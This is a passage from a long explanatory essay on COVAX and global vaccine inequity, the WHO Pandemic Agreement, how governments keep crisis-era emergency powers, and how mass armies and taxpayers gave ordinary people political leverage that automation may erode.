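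COVAX's early deals varied in how firmly they bound the sellers. *International Collaboration to Ensure Equitable Access to Vaccines for COVID‐19* lists 170 million doses from AstraZeneca under a purchase agreement and 200 million from the Serum Institute of India under another agreement. COVAX had only a memorandum of understanding for 500 million doses from Johnson & Johnson and a "statement of intent" for 200 million from Sanofi and GSK. The rest of the two billion doses it hoped for in 2021 consisted of options and rights of first refusal. If the first two agreements count as firm contracts, they covered fewer than a fifth of the two billion doses.

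India was to supply more than half of those firm doses. In March 2021, as recorded infections there rose towards 400,000 a day, the Indian government stopped most vaccine exports, and the Serum Institute did not resume shipments to COVAX until November. Other governments restricted exports too. Italy blocked 250,000 doses on their way to Australia, and the United States gave its own orders priority for scarce materials.

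For the 2021 results, Nguyen (2021), in *COVAX Facility 2021 and beyond*, covers the money; *The Race for Global Equitable Access to COVID-19 Vaccines* covers the first quarter; *COVAX and COVID‐19 Vaccine Inequity* covers the year's total; and the consultancy Itad, which evaluated COVAX, covers the doses that went to poorer countries.

| | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Money for poorer countries' vaccines | $9.3 billion | $10.9 billion |
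| Doses delivered by the end of March | 100 million | 38 million |
| Doses delivered by the end of December | 2 billion | 957 million |
| Doses for low- and middle-income countries by the end of December | 950 million | 833 million |

COVAX raised more money than it had asked for and came fairly close to its target for poorer countries, but much of the money and most of the vaccine doses came late. By December 2021, people worldwide had received 9.72 billion doses. Only 73 million of these, under 1%, had gone to low-income countries, where about 9% of the world's people live.

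*COVAX and COVID‐19 Vaccine Inequity* mainly blames the rich countries' separate deals. *Political Prioritization of Access to Medicines and Right to Health* calls this argument "highly stretched", because the manufacturers kept their contracts and order books secret and may have chosen to serve COVAX last. Some of COVAX's critics blame patents. India and South Africa proposed suspending intellectual property rights for COVID-19 vaccines in October 2020, and more than 100 countries eventually supported the proposal. COVAX took no firm position on it, according to *Shared health governance, mutual collective accountability, and transparency in COVAX*. The World Trade Organization agreed on a much narrower measure in June 2022, when vaccines were already plentiful.

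COVAX also had its own problems. Itad's *Lessons from COVAX* (2026) finds that nobody was responsible for the whole chain from factory to clinic. Many countries lacked refrigerators and trained staff, and money for delivery often came too late. These weaknesses mattered more once vaccines were arriving in quantity. The advance purchases and export bans best explain why there were hardly any doses to deliver in the first half of 2021.

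### Lives lost to unequal supply

Watson and colleagues estimated that 156,900 more people would have lived if every country that COVAX served with donor funding had vaccinated 20% of its eligible population by December 2021. WHO had set a target of 40% for every country, and meeting it would have saved 599,300 lives. Both calculations add doses where they were missing without taking any from other countries.

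Moore, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing*, instead kept the world's vaccine supply fixed and divided it among 152 countries in proportion to their populations. They estimated that this would have prevented 1.3 million deaths by the end of 2021. Deaths would have fallen by 39% in low-income countries but risen by about 22% in high-income ones, where fewer people would have been protected as restrictions eased. If richer countries had kept their restrictions for longer to compensate, deaths worldwide would have fallen by more than a third. Most of the benefit disappeared in simulations where countries gave doses away only after offering them to everyone over 40 at home, because by then the virus had already spread widely in many poorer countries.

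Such models depend on guesses about how people would have behaved and when new variants would have appeared. In all of them, unequal supply caused at least hundreds of thousands of deaths. But the 1.3 million figure depends on a real sacrifice by the countries whose agreement would have been needed.

### Two verdicts and a defence

Two expert groups judged the response as a whole. One was an Independent Panel requested by WHO's members and led by Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia. In May 2021 the Panel reported that WHO could have declared an emergency on 22 January 2020, eight days before it did. The Panel called February 2020 a lost month, in which most governments waited to see what would happen while they could still have contained the virus. It asked rich countries to give poorer ones a billion vaccine doses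 by September 2021. At a summit in June they offered 54 million, but soon afterwards the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, promised 870 million over the following year.

In its September 2022 report, the Lancet Commission, appointed by the medical journal and chaired by the economist Jeffrey Sachs, called the death toll "a massive global failure at multiple levels". It criticised WHO for acting too slowly and governments for failing to cooperate on supplies and money. WHO welcomed many of the recommendations but replied that the Commission had overlooked how quickly WHO acted in the first weeks.

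COVAX's defenders compare it with the response to the 2009 swine flu pandemic, when rich countries ordered almost all the vaccine in advance. WHO eventually sent about 78 million donated doses to 77 countries, mostly after the danger had passed. COVAX's first shipment to Ghana arrived in February 2021, eleven weeks after Britain began vaccinating. By the time it closed at the end of 2023, COVAX had delivered almost two billion doses to 146 countries and territories. According to Bizcommunity, 52 of the 92 poorer ones relied on it for more than half of their supply. By Gavi's own figures, which Kettler (2023) presents in *Lessons from COVID-19 vaccine introduction*, COVAX had prevented 2.7 million deaths by the end of 2022.

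The defence is right that governments cooperated more than they had during the 2009 swine flu pandemic. But swine flu was much milder, so they had less reason to cooperate then, and improving on that record doesn't show that they did what they could. The Panel and the Commission measured the response against what the danger required.

### Could not, or would not?

By late 2021, the world had enough vaccine and enough money to protect the most vulnerable people in its poorest countries. Low-income countries have about 700 million people. Two doses for a fifth of them would have taken 280 million doses, and they had received 73 million by December 2021. The missing 207 million were about 2% of all doses people had received worldwide by then. COVAX raised a little over $12 billion, less than a thousandth of what governments spent or lent to support their own economies.

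Italia, Della Rossa and Dercole (2023), in *Model-informed health and socio-economic benefits of enhancing global equity and access*, found that dividing the existing vaccines equally would not have stopped the pandemic. About a third more people would also have needed access to vaccines. This shortage was partly a matter of will, because governments could have paid for more factories in 2020.

One can sometimes tell the two kinds of failure apart by asking whose consent an action needed. In the spring of 2021 the United States held tens of millions of AstraZeneca doses that its regulator had not authorised for Americans. It lent about 4 million to Mexico and Canada in March, and in late April it promised to give away up to 60 million once officials had checked their quality. It could have made that promise earlier without anyone else's agreement, so the delay was a failure of will. The African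 Union wanted to buy vaccines for its members and had arranged the finance, but it needed manufacturers to agree to supply them. It secured its main order, for 220 million Johnson & Johnson doses, only in March 2021, and deliveries began in August.

Most of what went wrong lies between these two cases. A prime minister who gave away half of the country's doses in January 2021 would have let some citizens die, and would have had to explain this to voters. Governments were willing to spend trillions to protect their own people, but not to put foreigners first or even treat them equally. Sharing could still have served their interests. *Supply chains create global benefits from improved vaccine accessibility* estimates that an equitable distribution would have been worth $950 billion a year more to the world economy than one in which the countries that made vaccines served all their own people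 first. *How enlightened self-interest guided global vaccine sharing benefits all* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar case on medical grounds.

But a country that shared alone would have borne the whole burden and received only part of this benefit. Some governments might have shared if they had been sure that the others would too. Ingham and Lovett would count this as a lack of ability. A historian who looked only at the result could not tell these governments from ones that did not care.

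The capacity to share vaccines also looks finkish, meaning that it disappears when it is called on. In 2019 a government could have promised to share vaccines without giving up much, but by the time the promise would have mattered, every dose was badly needed at home. Governments could agree to share before the next pandemic, but Gavi doubts that this would be enough, because it expects them to protect their own citizens first whatever they have promised. It recommends securing money in advance and having manufacturers supply poorer countries at the same time as rich ones.

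### A bargain for the next pandemic

On 20 May 2025, WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding. In a pandemic, manufacturers that take part are to make 20% of their vaccines, tests and medicines available to WHO as they produce them, donating at least half of that. The agreement gives WHO no power to order lockdowns. Countries can't begin ratifying it until WHO's members have adopted an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them, and it will come into force only after 60 countries have ratified it.

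Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples of dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, and in return would get access to the products that companies develop from them. In 2007 Indonesia stopped giving WHO samples of bird flu, because companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Four years later WHO's members agreed on a similar system for pandemic influenza, under which manufacturers sign contracts that reserve some of their output for WHO. The annex would extend this idea to other diseases.

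Negotiators missed their first deadline, and in May 2026 WHO's members gave them another year, as Buder (2026) reports in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*. African countries want samples and data to stay with countries or regions, and companies to sign contracts before they get access. The European Union's rival proposal also includes binding contracts, but it differs on where the data should be held, who may use it and when a company's obligations begin. Some negotiators point out that companies may find genetic sequences elsewhere. If they can, poorer countries have less to bargain with than Indonesia had in 2007. Pakistan, speaking for its region, answered that finding a sequence somewhere is no substitute for timely, lawful and traceable access, according to Cullinan (2026) in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*.

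The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 without an agreement, although the chairs reported substantial progress. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) lists further rounds for January, February and March. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives the new deadline as May 2027, more than seven years after Zhang released the genome.

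The United States will not be part of the bargain. President Trump ordered its withdrawal from WHO on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The same order ended American participation in the talks, according to Healthcare Digital's *How Will Trump’s WHO Departure Affect the US' Healthcare?*. The withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026. The CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) attributes it to WHO's mishandling of the pandemic, its failure to reform and political influence from its members. WHO (2026) replied that the decision makes the United States and the world less safe.

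WHO has lost the United States, long its largest funder, and the pandemic agreement will not include the country, which is home to Pfizer, Moderna and Johnson & Johnson. These companies could still sign contracts with WHO. But the agreement only calls for members to keep emergency trade restrictions proportionate and temporary, and it places no obligations on a nonmember government that decides to keep doses at home.

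## What emergency powers leave behind

At least 125 governments declared a state of emergency over COVID-19, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, a chapter of Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt's book *State of Emergency* (2024). A declaration usually lets ministers issue orders without the normal votes and suspend some rights. People mostly accept this because they expect it to end. It often does, but governments have also kept powers, taxes and agencies they acquired in a crisis, and some have used a crisis to escape the control of the people they govern.

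### The ratchet

Robert Higgs, the economic historian who disputed the idea of wartime prosperity, argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that American government grew in each great crisis of the twentieth century and then shrank only part of the way back. This is the ratchet effect. He divided each episode into five stages:

1. Before the crisis, government grows slowly.
2. The crisis begins, and government expands abruptly.
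3. Government stays at its new size while the crisis lasts.
4. The crisis ends, and government shrinks.
5. Slow growth resumes, but from a higher level than government would have reached without the crisis.

A government that is bigger after a war than before it might have grown anyway, so the ratchet is only the growth beyond what would have happened without the war. Higgs also required this extra growth to last. Suppose an index of government size stands at 100 before a war and normally rises by 2% a year, which would take it to 122 in ten years. If the war pushes the index to 200 and it falls back to 140 by the tenth year, the ratchet accounts for 18 points. If it falls to 115 instead, government has grown since before the war, but there is no ratchet.

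| | Before | Wartime peak | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First World War** | | | |
| US federal spending, share of national output | Under 2% (1916) | 23% (1919) | 3% (1925) |
| Civilian federal employees | 0.4 million (1916) | 0.85 million (1918) | 0.55 million (1925) |
| **Second World War** | | | |
| US federal spending, share of national output | 10% (1940) | 43% (1944) | 11% (1948) |
| Civilian federal employees | 1.0 million (1940) | 3.8 million (1945) | 2.1 million (1948) |

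Spending fell further after the world wars than the word "ratchet" suggests. Interest on the national debt rose from 3% of the federal budget in 1916 to about 30% in 1925, so much of the increase that remained after the First World War was the cost of the war itself. After the Second World War, federal spending as a share of the economy returned almost to its prewar level, although the government kept twice as many civilian employees as before. The lasting rise came with the Korean War, and the share has stayed above 15% since 1952.

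Higgs cared more about authority than about spending. In 1917 Congress gave the president power over gold and foreign exchange through the Trading with the Enemy Act. The act stayed in force after the war, and in March 1933 Franklin Roosevelt used it to close every bank in the country. In 1918 a wartime labour board upheld workers' right to join unions and bargain collectively, and Congress wrote very similar rights into law in 1933 and 1935. American employers began deducting income tax from wages in 1943 and still do. But the War Production Board closed within three months of Japan's surrender, and most price controls had gone by the end of 1946.

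Higgs thought governments take on new authority in a crisis partly because doing so hides costs. If a man would enlist for $3,000 a year and the army drafts him for $600, the budget shows only the $600, and he bears the other $2,400 himself. Voters who would refuse to pay the full amount in taxes may never notice it.

Many scholars think government doesn't fully return to its pre-crisis state because the staff and clients of each new agency defend it once the crisis is over. Higgs accepted this but thought people's beliefs had also changed. Americans who lived under wartime controls kept their churches, newspapers and elections, and many concluded that the old warnings about government control had been exaggerated. Some had also built careers on the controls.

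### Would government have grown anyway?

In 1961 the British economists Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman described a similar pattern, which they called the displacement effect. In quiet times, government spending is held down by how much tax voters will tolerate. A war makes them accept much higher taxes, and once they are used to paying, the government can spend the money on something else. War can also draw attention to neglected problems. The evacuation of British cities in 1939 showed many comfortable families how poor children lived. Government spending was roughly an eighth of British national income before 1914, about a quarter in the 1920s and just under 40% in 1950.

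Later tests gave the idea mixed support. The economist Richard Bird argued in 1972 that wars had raised spending for a time without clearly changing its long-run path. In 1985 the political scientists Karen Rasler and William Thompson found that great powers' spending and taxes had usually risen permanently after the largest wars, but usually not after smaller ones.

Sweden is a difficult case for Higgs's argument because it stayed out of both world wars and still acquired a large government. In a 2014 Econlib debate about his work, one reader answered that Sweden had gone through the same crises without fighting. Another pointed out that the United States had authorised a federal income tax, and Britain had curbed the House of Lords, before the First World War. Neither world war explains why Swedish public spending rose from about 31% of national output in 1960 to about 60% in 1980.

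The Independent Institute, a think tank that publishes Higgs's work, says American government was three to six times as large in the 1980s as in 1900 by conventional measures. But in an introduction to a symposium on the ratchet, it counts 1.9 million federal employees in January 1950 and 3 million in June 2024, while the population more than doubled. State and local governments, which run most of the country's schools, grew much faster. Crises seem to explain some of government's growth, especially its timing. Much of it would probably have happened anyway, because richer and older populations wanted schools, pensions and health care.

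### Emergency clauses

France put emergency provisions into its constitution in 1795, and about 90% of countries now have them. Only seventeen countries have dropped such provisions, and all except Austria later restored them. Countries therefore tend to keep these provisions once they adopt them, though this doesn't show how often governments use the powers.

Bjørnskov and Voigt score each constitution from 0 to 1 on six questions and take the average. Three questions concern how easily a government can start an emergency: who declares it, who must approve it and what grounds suffice. The other three ask whether the government can then dissolve parliament, suspend rights, and censor the media or seize property. Suppose a prime minister can declare an emergency (1) on grounds of internal security (1), but parliament must approve it (0) and cannot be dissolved (0). The government can suspend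 some rights (0.67) and can censor the press but not seize property (0.33). This constitution scores 3 out of 6, or 0.5. Voigt (2021), in *Contracting for Catastrophe*, reports that the average constitution's score rose from 0.23 in 1950 to almost 0.35 in 2011.

To find out whether such powers save lives, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *Emergencies*, compared deaths from natural disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, adjusting for the number of people affected, population, income and other conditions. More people died where the constitution gave the government more emergency powers. By their main estimate, an increase of 0.18 in the score for those powers, a typical difference between countries, goes with about 16% more deaths.

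Bjørnskov and Voigt suspect that some governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. If misuse of emergency powers were causing the deaths, one would expect the link between the powers and deaths to be stronger in years when governments declared an emergency, but the study found no clear difference. Countries with permissive constitutions may have some other weakness that the analysis doesn't account for. The study doesn't establish that the powers cause deaths, though it gives little reason to think they save lives. Bjørnskov and Voigt also report that human rights suffer more where declaring an emergency is easier, although their main estimates for two human-rights indices are too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

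Constitutional wording seems to influence how often governments declare emergencies. Voigt reports that they declare more where the rules make it easy, but also that countries without emergency provisions are more likely to declare an emergency than countries with them. *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2018) suggests that even governments that took power in military coups respond to the wording.

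Governments break the rules too. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, classified 115 of 853 declarations as unlawful, or about 13%, and found that autocracies were more likely to make unlawful ones. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, found the reverse during the pandemic, when unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely among democracies.

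### Do emergencies damage democracy?

*When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019) found that 60 democracies studied from 1974 to 2016 were 59% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. A revised version, *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), raised the figure to 75%. Lührmann and Rooney used ratings from the Varieties of Democracy Institute (V-Dem), which asks more than 3,000 experts to judge the state of democracy in their countries. The ratings showed 54 cases of substantial erosion or breakdown, and the comparison accounted for economic development, inequality and other conditions (Lührmann and Rooney, *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy*, Good Authority, 2019).

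If 2% of democracies would erode in a given year without an emergency, a 75% increase would raise that to only 3.5%. Part of the increase may come from whatever made leaders declare the emergency. In the invented example below, emergencies have no effect. A democracy erodes in 2% of calm years and 6% of troubled ones, and leaders declare emergencies much more often in troubled years.

| | Years with an emergency | Of which democracy erodes | Years without one | Of which democracy erodes |
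|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 80 | 1.6 | 720 | 14.4 |
| Troubled | 100 | 6 | 100 | 6 |
| Total | 180 | 7.6 (4.2%) | 820 | 20.4 (2.5%) |

Democracy erodes about 70% more often in years with an emergency, but this doesn't show that emergencies cause the erosion. Lührmann and Rooney acknowledge this when they compare an emergency to a fever, which is a symptom of illness and may also make it worse.

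In Turkey, the emergency clearly made things worse. After a failed coup in July 2016, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan gained the power to issue decrees with the force of law. Lührmann and Rooney report that his government jailed more than 40,000 people accused of plotting, dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs and closed 1,500 civil groups. He might have weakened Turkish democracy anyway, but he could hardly have done it so quickly under ordinary law.

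Other governments have weakened democracy without relying mainly on a declared emergency. The Israel Democracy Institute says that India's government, without declaring a national emergency, issued so many presidential orders that it effectively ruled by decree. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* tentatively concludes that terrorism harms democracy mainly by speeding up the growth of the state and corroding politics, rather than through emergency powers.

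### What happened to the pandemic powers

V-Dem researchers also tracked how 144 governments behaved between March and December 2020. Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues (2021), in *Pandemic backsliding*, looked for seven kinds of violation:

- measures that discriminated against a group;
- breaches of rights that governments may never suspend, such as freedom from torture;
- violent or abusive enforcement;
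- emergency measures without an end date;
- rule by decree without proper scrutiny by the legislature;
- official disinformation about the virus;
- restrictions on the media.

Edgell and colleagues did not count an ordinary lockdown as a violation. They scored missing end dates from 0 to 2 and each of the other violations from 0 to 3, then divided the total by 20, the maximum. They found no relationship between violations and reported COVID-19 deaths. This is fairly good evidence that the violations were unnecessary, because governments that silence journalists can also hide deaths, which would make violations look more useful than they were. In December 2020, 43 of the countries still had emergency measures without a time limit.

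Most of the restrictions eventually lapsed. In Britain, most of the temporary powers in the Coronavirus Act expired in March 2022, at the end of the two years Parliament had set, though courts kept wider powers to hold hearings by video. The United States ended its national emergency in April 2023. Thailand's government kept its emergency decree until the end of September 2022, used it against protesters, and continued to prosecute some of them afterwards.

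Hungary's government replaced one emergency with another. In May 2022, days before its pandemic emergency was due to end, parliament amended the constitution to allow an emergency over a war in a neighbouring country. The government immediately declared one over the war in Ukraine and has extended it repeatedly. France was under a state of emergency for two years after the terrorist attacks of 2015. Before it ended in November 2017, parliament put versions of several emergency powers into ordinary law.

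### Who decides that there is an emergency?

Hobbes's sleeping people keep their authority only if their deputy can't stop them from waking. In 1922 the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi Party, argued that no constitution can guarantee this. "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception," he wrote. He reasoned that nobody can foresee what an extreme danger will require, so no constitution can settle in advance what the government may do. In his view, whoever decides that the danger justifies suspending the rules therefore has the highest authority, even if the constitution gives it to the people.

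Under Germany's Weimar constitution, parliament could lose its check on emergency powers by using it. Article 48 let the president issue emergency decrees and let parliament cancel them by majority vote. In July 1930 parliament voted to cancel two decrees. President Paul von Hindenburg dissolved parliament and issued a new version of the decrees before a new one was elected. In February 1933 he signed a decree suspending civil liberties, and the Nazis kept it in force until 1945.

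The constitutional reply to Schmitt is to divide the decision so that no single person makes it. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) explains that in republican Rome, the Senate proposed a dictatorship and one of the two consuls named the dictator, but could not name himself. The dictator had to leave office within six months. Rome appointed about ninety dictators over three centuries, and none overstayed. This limit failed later, when Sulla and Julius Caesar revived the office with armies behind them.

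Schmitt was right that written rules can't enforce themselves, but neither can ordinary laws, and governments usually obey those. Many constitutions still leave out basic protections. In 2017, 56% of constitutions with emergency provisions required someone else to approve a declaration, and 15% explicitly barred dissolving the legislature. In another survey, about 36% of constitutions set a time limit and let the legislature decide on extensions.

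Voigt defends emergency rules as protection against panic, because frightened citizens and politicians tend to overreact. Pettit's traveller used the same reasoning when giving a friend the passport before the temptation arose.

### A rising majority

Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, wanted emergency powers to become harder to keep as time passed. The government could act alone for a week or two. After that it would need the legislature's approval, by a growing majority. The table assumes a chamber of 100 members, all voting.

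| Period | Votes needed to continue | Opponents who can end the emergency |
|---|---|---|
| First two or three months | 51 | 50 |
| Next two months | 60 | 41 |
| Next two months | 70 | 31 |
| Every two months after that | 80 | 21 |

A government with 55 seats could win the first vote by itself. It would then need five votes from other parties, later 15, and finally 25. In Ackerman's own example, an emergency ends when only 79 members vote to continue it. He expected the government to use its powers more carefully because it would soon need its opponents' consent.

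American law does almost the opposite. A president can renew a national emergency every year, and Congress can end it only with a resolution that the president may veto. In early 2019 both houses voted to end Donald Trump's emergency on the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and the House voted 248 to 181 to override him, which was 58% and short of the two-thirds required. Under Ackerman's rule, the emergency would have ended as soon as a majority opposed it.

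The rule would also have made a difference in Turkey, if the government had obeyed it. Erdoğan's party and its nationalist ally held 357 of 550 seats, or 65%, which was enough for the 60% vote but not the 70% one. The emergency, which lasted two years, would have ended after about five months, before the April 2017 referendum that widened the president's powers. The threshold would have to apply to all seats, including those of members in prison. In November 2016 the police arrested the leaders of a pro-Kurdish opposition party and several of its other deputies. If the rule counted only members present, the absence of 40 opponents would have raised the government's share to 70%.

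Requiring a share of all seats, not just of votes cast, can also defeat a measure that has wide support. In March 2021 British MPs voted 484 to 76 to keep the Coronavirus Act's temporary powers. That was 86% of the votes cast but 74% of all MPs, so the vote would have fallen short of a threshold of 80% of all seats.

Ackerman designed the scheme for occasional terrorist attacks, which he thought would frighten people without threatening the state's survival. In a longer and deadlier crisis, a fifth of the legislature could block measures that most people wanted. He also conceded that officials who had an emergency procedure might use it for moderate troubles. *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (Tribe and Gudridge, 2004) criticises the whole idea of setting aside the normal constitution in times of peril. Other scholars have suggested that officials should openly break the law in extreme cases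 and seek public approval afterwards. Ackerman replied that such lawlessness could get out of control. Countries without emergency provisions also declare more emergencies, which favours strict rules over none, though this is only a correlation.

### Does using the power use it up?

Britain's experience in the Second World War suggests that people can give their government enormous power and later take it back. Parliament postponed the general election due in 1940 until the war in Europe was over. In July 1945 the public voted out Winston Churchill's government, which had held power over all persons and property. Using that power had also left the state more capable. The new Labour government founded the National Health Service with the help of a tax system that the war had greatly enlarged and officials who had learned to run hospitals nationally.

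A state can grow stronger without its people gaining more control over it. Turkey's government was also more powerful after its emergency, but its opponents had lost jobs, newspapers and organisations they would have needed to remove it. A tax office or a register of citizens adds to the people's latent control only if they can still replace those who run it.

Using emergency powers can also make people unwilling to grant them again. By September 2021, legislatures in at least 26 American states had passed laws that permanently limited public health powers. Some of these laws may prevent abuses, but they also left officials with less power to respond to the next epidemic than they had before COVID-19.

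## Why mobilization has needed ordinary people, and what automation changes

British voters could remove Churchill's government in 1945 partly because the First World War had led Parliament to extend the vote. Before 1914, about four in ten British men and all women could not vote in parliamentary elections. In February 1918, with millions of men in uniform, Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to most women over 30. The electorate almost tripled, to 21 million.

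Many historians and political scientists see reforms like this one as a bargain. A ruler who needs soldiers, workers and taxpayers can use force, but people under compulsion desert, hide their income and work badly, and the ruler has to pay guards. Offering them schools, pensions or a share in power is often cheaper. People therefore have leverage, which is the influence they get from being able to hurt the ruler by withholding work, taxes or obedience. An anonymous Athenian of the fifth century BC, who disliked democracy, still thought it fair that the poor had more power than the rich in Athens, because the poor rowed the warships.

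Most of Europe's universal suffrage laws date from around major wars. *Tearing at the Seams* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of research on automation and democracy, suggests that one reason is that a vote gives soldiers some means of enforcing a ruler's promises. A ruler who promises them money instead can break that promise once the war is over and they are no longer needed.

### The century of the mass army

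For most of modern history, governments put only a small part of their population into the army. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, collected figures for thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. The table covers the years when these powers were at war.

| Century | Average size of the armed forces | Largest | Average share of the population |
|---|---|---|---|
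| 17th | 95,000 | 362,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 732,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 2 million | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2.8 million | 12.5 million | 3.4% |

Before the railway, food was the main limit on the size of armies. An army took most of what it ate from the land around it, so a very large one would soon starve if it stayed in place. Napoleon's armies moved fast partly for this reason. France made the first major military use of railways in its Italian campaign of 1859, and trains could later supply armies of millions. From about 1970, cruise missiles and other precise weapons let a government strike from far away with few people.

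Onorato and his co-authors tested whether the size of the powers' wartime forces changed after 1859 and after 1970. After 1859 the forces were larger by about 2 million on average and took in an extra 2.1% of the population. After 1970 they shrank by about 1.2 million, and their share of the population fell by 2 percentage points. The French Revolution of 1789, which many scholars credit with inventing the nation in arms, made no clear difference across the thirteen countries. The researchers conclude that the mass army belonged to a limited period that depended on a particular state of technology.

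The case for railways is stronger than the case for missiles. An extra 1,000 kilometres of track was associated with roughly 44,000 more troops, and governments that expected a war tended to nationalise their railways rather than lay more track, so the link probably doesn't just reflect preparation for war. But the great powers have fought few wars since 1970, and leaving out both world wars noticeably changes the results. Mass armies also haven't vanished. Russia called up 300,000 reservists in September 2022, and hundreds of thousands of people left the country. The government then relied mainly on volunteers, and in some regions offered them signing bonuses worth more than a year's average wages, which suggests that even an autocrat may have to pay for soldiers.

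Some earlier rulers avoided bargaining with their own subjects by hiring foreign soldiers. In several key battles late in the Thirty Years War, foreigners made up more than four-fifths of the troops under Swedish command. Such an army is perhaps the closest precedent for an army of machines, except that mercenaries could mutiny if they weren't paid.

### Consent to the draft

Large armies needed conscription, because paying millions of soldiers what they could earn elsewhere would have required ruinous taxes. For a long time the rich could buy their way out. Until 1872, France let a conscript pay for a replacement, and in the American Civil War a man could avoid the Union's draft for $300. That rule helped provoke riots in New York in July 1863 that killed more than a hundred people. By the First World War, most of the great powers had conscription without such exemptions.

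In *Consent, Dissent, and Patriotism* (1997), the political scientist Margaret Levi explained why fairness mattered. She argued that people may accept a costly duty if they trust the government to keep its promises and believe that others are doing their share. She called this contingent consent. A law that applies to everyone helps with the problem that defeated the pair in Ingham and Lovett's model, because it gives each person a reason to expect that others will serve too.

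During the First World War, the Australian government wanted to conscript men for service overseas and put the question to a referendum in October 1916. Voters rejected conscription by about 72,000 votes out of more than 2.2 million, and rejected it again by a larger margin in December 1917. The public had used its latent control in the middle of a war, and the government obeyed and went on fighting with volunteers.

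Canada's government changed the electorate in its favour before the election of December 1917. It gave the vote to wives, mothers and sisters of soldiers serving overseas, who were likely to support conscription, and took it away from many citizens born in enemy countries. It won the election and enforced the draft. Many French-speaking Canadians had never accepted the policy, and soldiers killed at least four civilians during riots in Quebec City the following spring.

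### Higher taxes on the rich, and votes for the poor

Conscription also changed arguments about tax. People argued that if the state could send poor men to die, it should also be able to take money from the rich. British trade unionists called for the "conscription of wealth". The top rate of American income tax rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918, and the French rate from 2% to 50% between 1915 and 1920.

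In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage compared twenty countries over two centuries. Countries that mobilized large armies raised taxes on the rich much more than the others did, while giving the poor the vote did not reliably raise these taxes. Scheve and Stasavage think the argument for taxing the rich as compensation persuaded people only while mass war made sacrifices so unequal. The fall in America's top income tax rate from 70% in 1980 to 28% in 1988 fits their account, but Sweden also came to tax high incomes heavily without fighting a mass war.

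The evidence that war extended the vote is more mixed. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, after years of drafting men for the Vietnam War who were too young to vote. But Denmark and the Netherlands extended the vote during the First World War while staying neutral, and women in New Zealand had been voting since 1893. Military service often didn't win people the vote. Black Americans fought in both world wars, but Southern states kept most of their Black residents from voting until the 1960s. More than a million Indians served in the First World War, but Britain gave only a small minority of Indians the vote afterwards. Service seems to have helped groups that could already organise and whose anger the government feared.

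Onorato and colleagues find that democracies mobilized about 1.3 percentage points more of their people than other states, after adjusting for income, railways and other conditions. Voters may have been more willing to fight, or the influence may have run the other way, with governments extending the vote because they needed so many soldiers.

### States that live on oil

If rulers share power because they need people, they should share less when they need people less. Political scientists have looked for evidence of this in rentier states, whose governments live mainly on income from abroad, such as oil revenue, rather than on their citizens' taxes. In the block of flats, this would be like the managing agent earning so much from a phone mast on the roof that it no longer needed the owners' service charges. The owners could still vote, but refusing to pay would achieve nothing.

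In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that countries that exported a lot of oil were less democratic than otherwise similar countries. Their governments taxed little, spent freely to keep people content and could afford large security forces. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this "resource curse" in 2011. They followed countries over time, some from as early as 1800, and found that a country did not generally become less democratic as its resource income grew. Many oil exporters had been autocracies before they found oil. Jørgen Andersen and Ross answered in 2014 that the harm began only in the 1970s, when governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies and started keeping most of the profit.

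This answer makes sense, because oil can free a government from its taxpayers only if the government gets the money. But it leaves the theory with only a few decades of evidence, much of it from one region. Oil might also harm democracy in another way. Von Knebel explains that wealth that can't move abroad is easy to tax, so its owners have more to fear from poor voters. Norway was already a democracy when it found its oil, and has remained one.

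Even governments that can rely on oil money instead of taxes have to worry about their citizens revolting. When uprisings spread across the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and wages.

The Gulf states also show that doing useful work doesn't guarantee leverage. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population and do most of the work. Both economies would stop without them, but they have very little influence because employers can replace any one of them and the governments can deport those who strike.

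### What a general strike could cost

A simple case shows how automation affects strikes. Suppose a country produces output worth *Y* a year, and machines could produce a share *a* of that without workers. If everybody went on strike for a year, the country would lose at most (1 − *a*)*Y*. A government that cares only about output will give in if the concession costs less than the strike, so if the concession costs *C*, the threat works only while (1 − *a*)*Y* > *C*.

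Suppose *Y* is 1,000 and *C*, perhaps the cost of a better pension, is 50. A year-long strike would cost more than the pension until machines could produce 95% of output. But few people can live for a year without wages, so the table assumes that they can hold out for three months.

| Share that machines can produce alone | Loss if everybody strikes | Loss if half of the workers strike |
|---|---|---|
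| 20% | 200 | 100 |
| 50% | 125 | 62.5 |
| 60% | 100 | 50 |
| 80% | 50 | 25 |
| 95% | 12.5 | 6.25 |

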